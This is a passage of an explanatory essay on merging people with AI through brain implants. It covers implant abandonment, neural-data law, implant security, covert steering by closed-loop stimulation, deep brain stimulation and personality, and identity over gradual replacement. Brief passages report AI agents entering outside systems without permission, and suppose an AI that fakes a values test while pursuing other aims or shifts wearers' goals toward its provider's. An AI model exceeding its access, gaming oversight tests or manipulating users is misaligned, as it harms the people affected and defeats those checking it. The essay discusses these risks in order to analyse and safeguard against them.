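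A bankrupt company can't keep its promises, so the money to fulfill them has to be held where its creditors can't reach it, such as in an insurance fund. At $40,000 each, new stimulators for all 3,000 of Nuvectra's patients would have cost $120 million. If one company in five failed during the life of its implants, the fund would need about $8,000 per patient. That seems affordable for a device that already costs tens of thousands of dollars.

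Guaranteeing access to the AI would be much more expensive. If a merged person used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, at $2,400 a day, the bill would be $876,000 a year, about the price of 22 replacement stimulators. Most merged people might use far less, and prices could fall. Even so, no fund could guarantee unlimited use of the best model for life, though it might cover a basic one.

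The guarantee should also let people keep an implant that works. A promise of free removal wouldn't have helped Leggett.

**A fiduciary duty.** Doctors and lawyers have fiduciary duties, which means that the law requires them to put their patients' or clients' interests first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want AI that interprets brain signals to have similar duties, because users can't see how it reads them. They propose three:

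- *Loyalty*: the AI must not put profit or anyone else's interests above the user's, and must disclose anything that might affect its ability to serve them.
- *Care*: developers must design, test and monitor it competently, and it must support the user's ability to make informed decisions.
- *Confidentiality*: it must expose as little brain data as possible and share it only with informed consent.

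A second AI, called a guardian model, would enforce these duties while the first one worked. For example, when a paralysed woman is about to move a robotic arm, her brain might show signs of preparation before she is aware of deciding. The guardian would let the system prepare the movement but block it until she consciously intended it. It would also regularly compare the system's predictions with what she then did, and recalibrate the system if they stopped matching.

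This is the only one of the five remedies that deals directly with slanted service. Its main difficulty is that users can't inspect the guardian either. If the same company builds both models, it could slant both, so an outside body would have to inspect them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do call for legislation and oversight as well as technical design.

The duty of loyalty could also give people earlier warning. Timothy White, who had spoken to investors on ATI's behalf, did not learn that the company had collapsed until he contacted a doctor about his remote control. If ATI had been required to disclose threats to its service, he could have started looking for another treatment sooner. But an AI can't serve anyone once its provider has switched it off. The company would need its own duty to keep the service running, with funding to meet it, and the law would still have to specify when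 public safety outweighs loyalty to the user.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Most laws on neurotechnology protect brain data. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which strongly emphasizes mental privacy and freedom of thought. It doesn't bind governments, so a person with an abandoned implant can't use it to make a company provide support.

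Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-recording headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The ruling gave him control over his data, but he hadn't asked Emotiv to keep a service running.

In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and Montana and Connecticut added their own protections in 2025. In September 2025, three U.S. senators introduced the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study how to protect neural data but would not create a right to continued service. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that strict rules for all neural data could hold back useful research, since a cheap headset may reveal little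 more about someone than other data that the law already covers.

Continued support for an implant mostly depends on research guidelines and contracts. International guidelines tell researchers to plan for continued access to treatments that have clearly helped participants, but a study of 44 researchers and patients cited in *Consent in flux* found no clear standard on whether people should keep an experimental implant after a trial. Insurers can refuse to pay for upkeep because the implant is still experimental, according to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. Abandonment had no settled definition until recently. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a group that found only 7 relevant articles among 734 before it agreed on one. Under that definition, abandonment includes failing to provide reasonable medical, technical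 or financial support during the device's stated lifetime.

The European Union's rules on cloud services come closer to what a merged person would need. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days, and from January 2027 the provider can't charge them for switching. However, The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the rules don't protect customers whose provider stops serving them. Nobody has yet ruled on whether they cover access to AI models.

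| Measure | Protects brain data? | Protects continuity of service? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, as advice to governments | No enforceable right |
| Chile's constitution and court ruling | Yes | No |
| US state laws on neural data | Yes | No |
| MIND Act | Proposes a study | No |
| International research guidelines | Not their main purpose here | Yes, as guidance for trials |
| EU cloud-switching rules | Not their main purpose | Partly, when the customer chooses to leave |

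Privacy and continuity can also conflict. Deleting Girardi's recordings protected him because he didn't need them to think. If a bankrupt provider deleted a merged person's records to comply with a privacy law, it might destroy the only copy of their memories. A law written for merged people would have to require the provider to give them a usable copy before deleting the records.

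## Whether a merged mind would remain the person's own

A merged mind could stop being the person's own in three ways. Somebody could break into the link, the link could gradually change what the wearer wants, or the machine's share of the mind could grow until it replaced the person. Researchers have already broken into some medical devices, and brain stimulation changes some patients' moods within minutes. Replacement is still a thought experiment, but it matters a great deal for the proposals of Kurzweil and McConaghy, who would get around the brain's slowness by letting most of a person's thinking move outside it.

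### Breaking into the link

Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) say in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that research on protecting implants lags far behind the implants themselves. An attacker could tamper with a device before it reached the patient, intercept its signals, or attack the phone, decoder or cloud server it connects to. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about remote attacks, because few people can physically reach a device inside someone's skull.

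Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven implant designs, including an early one from Neuralink, encrypted its data. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Encryption uses power, which implants have little of, but a research design called HALO encrypted data within a 15-milliwatt limit.

Stolen brain recordings could reveal more over time. Bagley and colleagues describe researchers who identified more than fifty kinds of mental process in brain scans that others had archived for unrelated purposes. A thief could therefore keep recordings that mean little today and decode them in ten years with better AI. People cannot protect themselves by changing how their brain represents their memories, as they would change a stolen password.

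Instead of stealing the data, criminals might encrypt it and demand payment for the key, as they do in ransomware attacks. Bagley and colleagues count more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks in the first nine months of 2025, nearly 50 per cent more than a year earlier. A company can restore its files from a backup, but a merged person without one might have to pay to recover their memories.

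Small yearly risks add up over the life of an implant. If the chance of a serious break-in were 1 per cent a year, for example, the chance of at least one in 15 years would be

$$1 - 0.99^{15} \approx 0.14,$$

and over 50 years it would be about 39 per cent. A flaw in a popular implant could also expose millions of people on the same day.

The attacks that Schroder and colleagues cite are mostly researchers' demonstrations. In 2011, for instance, a team took control of an insulin pump remotely. Others have shown that carefully altered sights or sounds can make a brain-computer interface misread its user. Schroder and colleagues give no example of a criminal taking over a patient's brain implant. That is reassuring about existing implants, but an attacker would gain little from most of them, and none stores a person's memories.

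The part of a merged mind that runs in the cloud may also be hard to defend, since in 2026 AI agents got into outside organisations' systems without permission. An unaligned AI that already did part of someone's thinking would have access without breaking in.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the FDA puts brain implants in its highest-risk class of medical devices. The agency's cybersecurity advice wasn't binding until Congress passed a law in 2022. Companies that apply to sell a new device now have to explain how they will find and fix security flaws after it goes on sale, and list all the software it contains. The European Union also puts implants that stimulate the brain in its highest class, but puts devices that only monitor in a lower one.

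Schroder and colleagues think these rules leave too much to the manufacturer. They want regulators to require encryption for data that leaves the brain, separate logins for viewing data and changing settings, and software updates that don't need surgery. Patients should also be able to turn off the wireless connection.

These rules are sensible for a device that helps someone move a cursor, but some would be harder to apply to a merge. A patient can disconnect a cursor implant when they aren't using it. A merged person who disconnected to be safe would lose part of their thinking, so they would probably stay connected. Updates create a similar difficulty, because an implant keeps its flaws for years without them, but the ability to receive them gives an attacker another way in.

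Istvan's Faraday cage wouldn't fully solve the problem. Bagley and colleagues report that researchers have extracted information from a computer inside such a cage through its magnetic field.

### How a two-way link could steer someone

A link that both reads and stimulates can influence its wearer through a repeating loop:

1. Sensors record brain activity, and a decoder estimates something about the wearer's state, such as whether their mood is low.
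2. Software chooses a pattern of stimulation that it expects to move that state towards a target.
3. Electrodes deliver the stimulation.
4. Sensors record what happened, and the software repeats whatever worked.

Doctors already use loops like this. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression* describes an experimental device that interrupts brain activity linked to a woman's low mood. She wanted this target, but the loop would work just as well with one that somebody else had chosen, such as making a person more willing to spend money.

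Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such a system could influence the wearer within milliseconds, before they were aware of it. They also point out that some headbands sold as sleep aids record brain activity and respond to it with sound, so a device can do both without surgery. Privacy laws mostly restrict who may see a person's data and do little to prevent this kind of influence.

Steering someone would take much less understanding of the brain than giving them a new idea. Software could do it without decoding what the person's thoughts meant, as long as it had a signal that correlated with the intended mood or choice and enough attempts to find which stimulation made that mood or choice more likely.

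A standard model of choice shows why the wearer might not notice. Let *u* be how strongly someone prefers one of two options, and *b* the extra push from the stimulator. The chance that they choose that option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u+b)}}.$$

If the wearer has no preference, *u* is zero, and a push of 0.2 raises the chance that they choose the favoured option from 50 to 55 per cent, or one extra choice in every twenty. Each choice would feel like their own. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the wearer would have to compare about 1,600 such choices made with the stimulator on with 1,600 made with it off. A provider with a million wearers would gain about 50,000 extra choices each time they all faced such a decision.

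Nobody knows how large *b* could be for a complicated choice. Present stimulators are so crude that influencing a choice might also cause tingling or a strange mood, which would reveal the influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that present decoders can't read arbitrary thoughts and need much cooperation from the user. The best evidence about how stimulation affects moods and choices comes from medicine.

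### What deep brain stimulation does to personality

In deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, surgeons usually place electrodes in circuits that control movement. Circuits for emotion and self-control run close by, so the current may affect them too. For obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), doctors deliberately stimulate areas involved in mood and reward.

Deep brain stimulation can change a person's mood very quickly. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* draws on interviews with 14 patients. One had been feeling negative and was "thriving" two minutes after the stimulator came on. Another compared it to suddenly being in love, and a third felt happier but also more indifferent. These patients knew when the device came on, but someone whose stimulator changed its settings without their knowledge might attribute a good mood to something else, such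 as the weather.

People may also miss changes in themselves that others can see. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study by Pham and colleagues, who tested 40 people with Parkinson's before surgery and again three months later. The patients had become more impulsive and less persistent. Their close relatives also thought the patients had become less likely to consider consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged on this. The relatives could have been wrong, since they knew about the operation and may have been looking for changes. Even so, a merged person's report that they haven't changed would be weak evidence.

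Other studies don't show a consistent pattern. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, found very little evidence that stable traits change. Among the impulsivity studies they list, one found no change, one found an increase, and the study of 40 patients had mixed results. The only randomised trial to measure personality found no change in conscientiousness or neuroticism, and either no change or a decline in extraversion, agreeableness and openness.

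Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, argue that ethicists have given far too much weight to a few cases. They searched more than 1,535 articles and found many more theoretical discussions of personality change than studies of patients. Exaggerated fears could put people off a treatment that would help them. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that claims should match the evidence, but they think the bubble needs "deflating, but not bursting".

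The question is hard to answer partly because researchers don't agree on what personality is. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* contrasts a definition that covers only a person's lasting traits with one that includes even how they sense and move. Someone whose tremor disappeared would have undergone a personality change under the broader definition but perhaps not under the narrower one.

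It is also hard to tell what caused a change. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* explains that Parkinson's itself can alter mood, motivation and judgement. Some of the drugs for it can cause compulsive gambling, and patients who take less of them after successful surgery may become apathetic. In interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (Chacón Gámez, Brugger and Biller-Andorno, 2021), patients and their families reported impulsiveness, irritability and euphoria after the operation, but some of these changes were temporary.

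Both sides of the dispute could be right about different patients. Suppose that 2 of 40 patients become dramatically more impulsive, each by two standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people). The group's average rises by only

$$\frac{2 \times 2}{40} = 0.1$$

standard deviations, which a study of that size can't reliably distinguish from chance. The average patient can be fine while a few families are right that someone they love has changed.

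Deep brain stimulation is only a rough guide to merging. It treats sick people, and doctors can often reverse a bad effect by changing the settings. But these side effects came from fairly simple devices that weren't designed to change personality. A link that adjusted itself to influence its wearer could probably do more.

### People who felt more themselves, and people who lost that

Several of the 18 OCD patients in *Becoming more oneself?* said that deep brain stimulation had made them feel like themselves again. *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers before the operation and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with the person they had been before the illness, but they were still far from the person they wanted to be.

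The treatment was meant to change these patients. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that a personality change that would be a side effect in Parkinson's may be part of recovery from OCD. A safeguard that prevented all change would therefore keep some people from getting better.

When patients decide which changes are good, stimulation can influence their decision. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes a woman whose stimulator did nothing for her OCD but made her noticeably happier, and who asked to keep it on. She may have been right, since happiness is worth having. But people made content by a device could approve of it regardless of what else it did to them.

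A device can affect someone's sense of self without stimulating the brain. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the 15 people who had received an implant that predicted epileptic seizures and sent warnings to a handheld device. Four felt more confident or in control, and one of them said of the implant, "it became me". A fifth ignored the warnings. The sixth, who had never thought of herself as an epileptic, became depressed because the device was always beeping and showing red, and felt she had no control over what she did.

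The interviews covered only six people, so they can't show how common either reaction is. But the warnings were accurate and not manipulative, and they still led one person to feel sick all the time. People wearing a knowledge cloud would receive far more information about themselves than these warnings gave.

People can also lose track of whether they or the computer did something. In a talk on brain-computer interfaces, Gilbert quoted a user who sometimes thought they had performed a task perfectly but got worse feedback than expected. The user couldn't tell whether the mistake was theirs or the computer's. A merged person might be similarly unsure whether a decision or belief was their own.

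Rita Leggett couldn't go to the supermarket alone and barely left the house before she received an implant that warned her of seizures, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*. She later had to give up the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) draws on interviews over six years with one participant in a trial of such implants. The participant felt more capable with the device and suffered lasting harm after its removal. The paper calls this the first reported case of its kind and argues that the removal may have violated the participant's rights.

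Another user, whom Gilbert quoted in his talk, compared losing a device to the trauma of their spinal cord injury. Grief like this shows that users can sincerely believe a machine is part of them, which Urban found so hard to imagine about Musk's AI layer. It doesn't prove that the device had become part of the person, because people also grieve for a lost home or an ability they relied on.

### Schneider's argument that the person would end

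Susan Schneider thinks that merging with AI could kill the person. In a *Financial Times* article quoted by The Next Web (2019), she warned that there would be "a point at which you end your life". Something that talked and acted like the person might carry on without anyone, itself included, realising that the person had died.

She illustrates this with a story by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, which *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be "Suicide for the mind"* summarises. In the story, everyone receives a chip called the jewel at birth, and by adulthood it has learned to copy their thoughts and behaviour perfectly. Surgeons then remove the brain, and the jewel takes over.

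Schneider reasons that the brain and the jewel must be two different things because they exist side by side for years. Throughout that time, the person's consciousness belongs to the brain. Destroying the brain doesn't turn the jewel into that person, any more than destroying a painting turns a perfect copy into the original. So the person dies, and the jewel continues with their memories.

The argument is strong against copying, but a merge might not involve a copy. Kurzweil expects people to add to their brains and replace parts of them gradually, so that there is never a complete second mind. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he points out that the body constantly replaces the material it is made of. He compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water is always changing. He argues that if people survive the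 slow replacement of their molecules, they can survive the slow replacement of their neurons by machines.

Kurzweil himself saw a difficulty with the idea that a person survives gradual replacement. The process could produce exactly the same machine as copying the whole brain at once, and he accepted that a copy made while the original was still alive would be someone else. It is strange for only one of two identical machines to be the person just because engineers built it slowly.

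### Replacing a brain 1 per cent at a time

Suppose that every month surgeons replace 1 per cent of a woman's brain with electronic parts that do the same job. After 100 months, or a little over eight years, none of the original brain remains. She goes to work throughout, her friends notice nothing, and she says she feels like herself.

Whether a person would survive merging with AI depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On a *bodily continuity* view, they must keep the same living body, or at least enough of the same living brain. On a *psychological continuity* view, they must keep an unbroken chain of memories, intentions and character. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the question of survival may have no answer and that it matters less than people think.

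| View | After 50 months | After 100 months |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily continuity | Probably still her, since half of her brain is alive | She has died, if survival requires living tissue |
| Psychological continuity | Still her, if the new parts preserve her mind | Still her, on the same condition |
| Parfit | There may be no answer | There may be no answer, but what matters could have survived |

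Kurzweil holds a kind of psychological continuity view. Schneider's argument about the jewel fits better with bodily continuity, because it depends on the assumption that a person stays with their original brain. But some who hold a bodily view would accept the electronic parts, since each one joins a working brain and takes over part of its work, much as new molecules do.

Both Kurzweil and Schneider have trouble with the case. Kurzweil can say that no single operation kills the woman, but many harmless steps can add up to a harmful change. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them eventually leaves no heap. Schneider has to say when the woman died. It would be odd if she survived the 63rd operation and the 64th killed her, when both were equally small.

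Parfit argued that there needn't be a sharp line. He described a similar series of cases, in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells, and concluded that the question "Is it still me?" is empty in the middle cases, meaning that someone who knew every fact about the operations would have nothing left to discover. He thought that what matters is how much of the person's psychology continues, which is a matter of degree.

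The degree depends on how accurate the new parts are. If each operation preserves a share *f* of her memories and values, the share left after *n* operations is

$$R = f^{\,n}.$$

| Preserved each time | Left after 50 operations | Left after 100 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 61% |
| 99% | 61% | 37% |

This assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody restores what is lost. Parfit called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as people normally have from one day to the next. At 99 per cent accuracy, an unbroken chain of strong connections links the woman from each month to the next. But if the 37 per cent is a fair measure of her remaining links, the survivor isn't strongly connected to the woman who agreed to the first operation.

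Ordinary life can have the same result. An eighty-year-old may remember little about being eight and want different things, but people don't usually say that the child died. The losses in the table would be more worrying if they happened in eight years instead of seventy, or if they all changed her in ways that suited someone else.

A merge could also change someone without replacing anything. In Kurzweil's example, a person borrows a billion modules in the cloud to add to the 300 million in their brain. The brain then supplies only 23 per cent of the modules, even if every neuron is intact. Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, asks at what point someone who keeps adding enhancements would stop being the same person. The formula above doesn't resolve this question because it measures only what a person has lost, not how much they have added relative to what remains.

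Schneider also worries that electronic parts might not support consciousness, in which case the woman's inner life might fade while she continued to behave normally. In her book *Artificial You*, Schneider suggests testing this by replacing parts of a brain with chips and asking whether the person notices anything missing. A yes would be important evidence that the chips don't support consciousness. But if the chips did exactly what the neurons did, the person would say no whether or not any consciousness had been lost.

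### Whether the merge wins if the survivor wants something else

People who merge with AI want to stay alive, while those who support merging for safety want human aims to keep guiding the most powerful minds. A merge may not achieve both.

| | The survivor has her values | The survivor has different values |
|---|---|---|
| **The survivor is her** | The merge has worked | She is alive, but no longer wants what she merged to protect |
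| **The survivor is someone else** | She has died, but her aims continue | She has lost both |

If Schneider is right and people would not survive a merge, it would be a disaster for those who had it, and anyone who had paid to stay alive would not get what they paid for. The merge might still protect everyone else if the successors cared about people and treated them well. Humanity might then see it as less than a complete failure, as with someone who dies and leaves everything to children who share their ideals.

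The opposite outcome would be worse for Musk's plan. Suppose that Kurzweil is right and everyone survives, but over twenty years their AI layers change what they want until it matches the goals of the AI or its provider. The merged people would say they were happy, but human aims would have disappeared just as surely as if a separate AI had taken over. So the merge can't count as a success merely because the survivors are human or because they approve of what they have become.

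A merged person's values must still be able to change. If people had merged in 1800 and kept all their opinions, they would still hold some that nearly everyone now finds appalling. Whether a changed value is still the person's own depends on how it changed. Someone persuaded by a good argument can explain why they changed their mind, and could change it back after hearing a better one. But if a brain stimulator made an idea feel right, the person might give equally fluent reasons without knowing where the feeling came from.

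### A test of whether values have lasted

Wilt and colleagues describe a method that could serve as a starting point. Before deep brain stimulation, patients say which goals and qualities matter most to them, and then rate them over the course of the treatment. Questionnaires designed by researchers can miss what a particular patient cares about. A test for merged people could work like this:

1. Before merging, the person records what they value and makes some choices that cost them something, such as giving money to a cause. They also say which changes they would welcome. An independent body keeps the record.
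2. After merging, they face similar choices with different stimulation settings, without knowing which setting is active.
3. Relatives and friends give their own ratings, because the person may not notice a change.
4. The independent body compares the results with the original record, and with changes in similar people who have no link.

The last comparison is necessary because everyone changes. What matters is

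$$\text{excess change} = \text{change in merged people} - \text{change in the comparison group}.$$

If merged people's ratings moved by an average of 1.5 points out of 10 in five years, and other people's moved by 0.9, the excess would be 0.6 points. Investigators could use that excess to decide where to look, though it wouldn't show whether the change was good.

Comparing each result with the original record is just as important, because a loss of 0.5 per cent a month would be almost impossible to detect from one check to the next but would reach 39 per cent after 100 months.

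The test becomes less useful as more of a person's thinking moves to the cloud. Someone who uses the cloud only for hard problems can still make choices with it switched off, but for someone who does nearly all their thinking there, switching it off would remove the ability to choose along with the influence. An AI that understood the test could also give the answers the person would once have given, while pursuing other aims the rest of the time. Choices with real consequences, made without an announced test, would be harder to fake, but a very capable AI might still manage it.

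Testing therefore has to begin while people can still return to their old way of thinking. Doctors could try an early version of the test on people who already have deep brain stimulators. For Parkinson's patients, comparing two settings that both control the tremor would be better than turning the stimulator off, because many would notice their tremor return and know it was off. The results would also help settle how often stimulation changes who people are.
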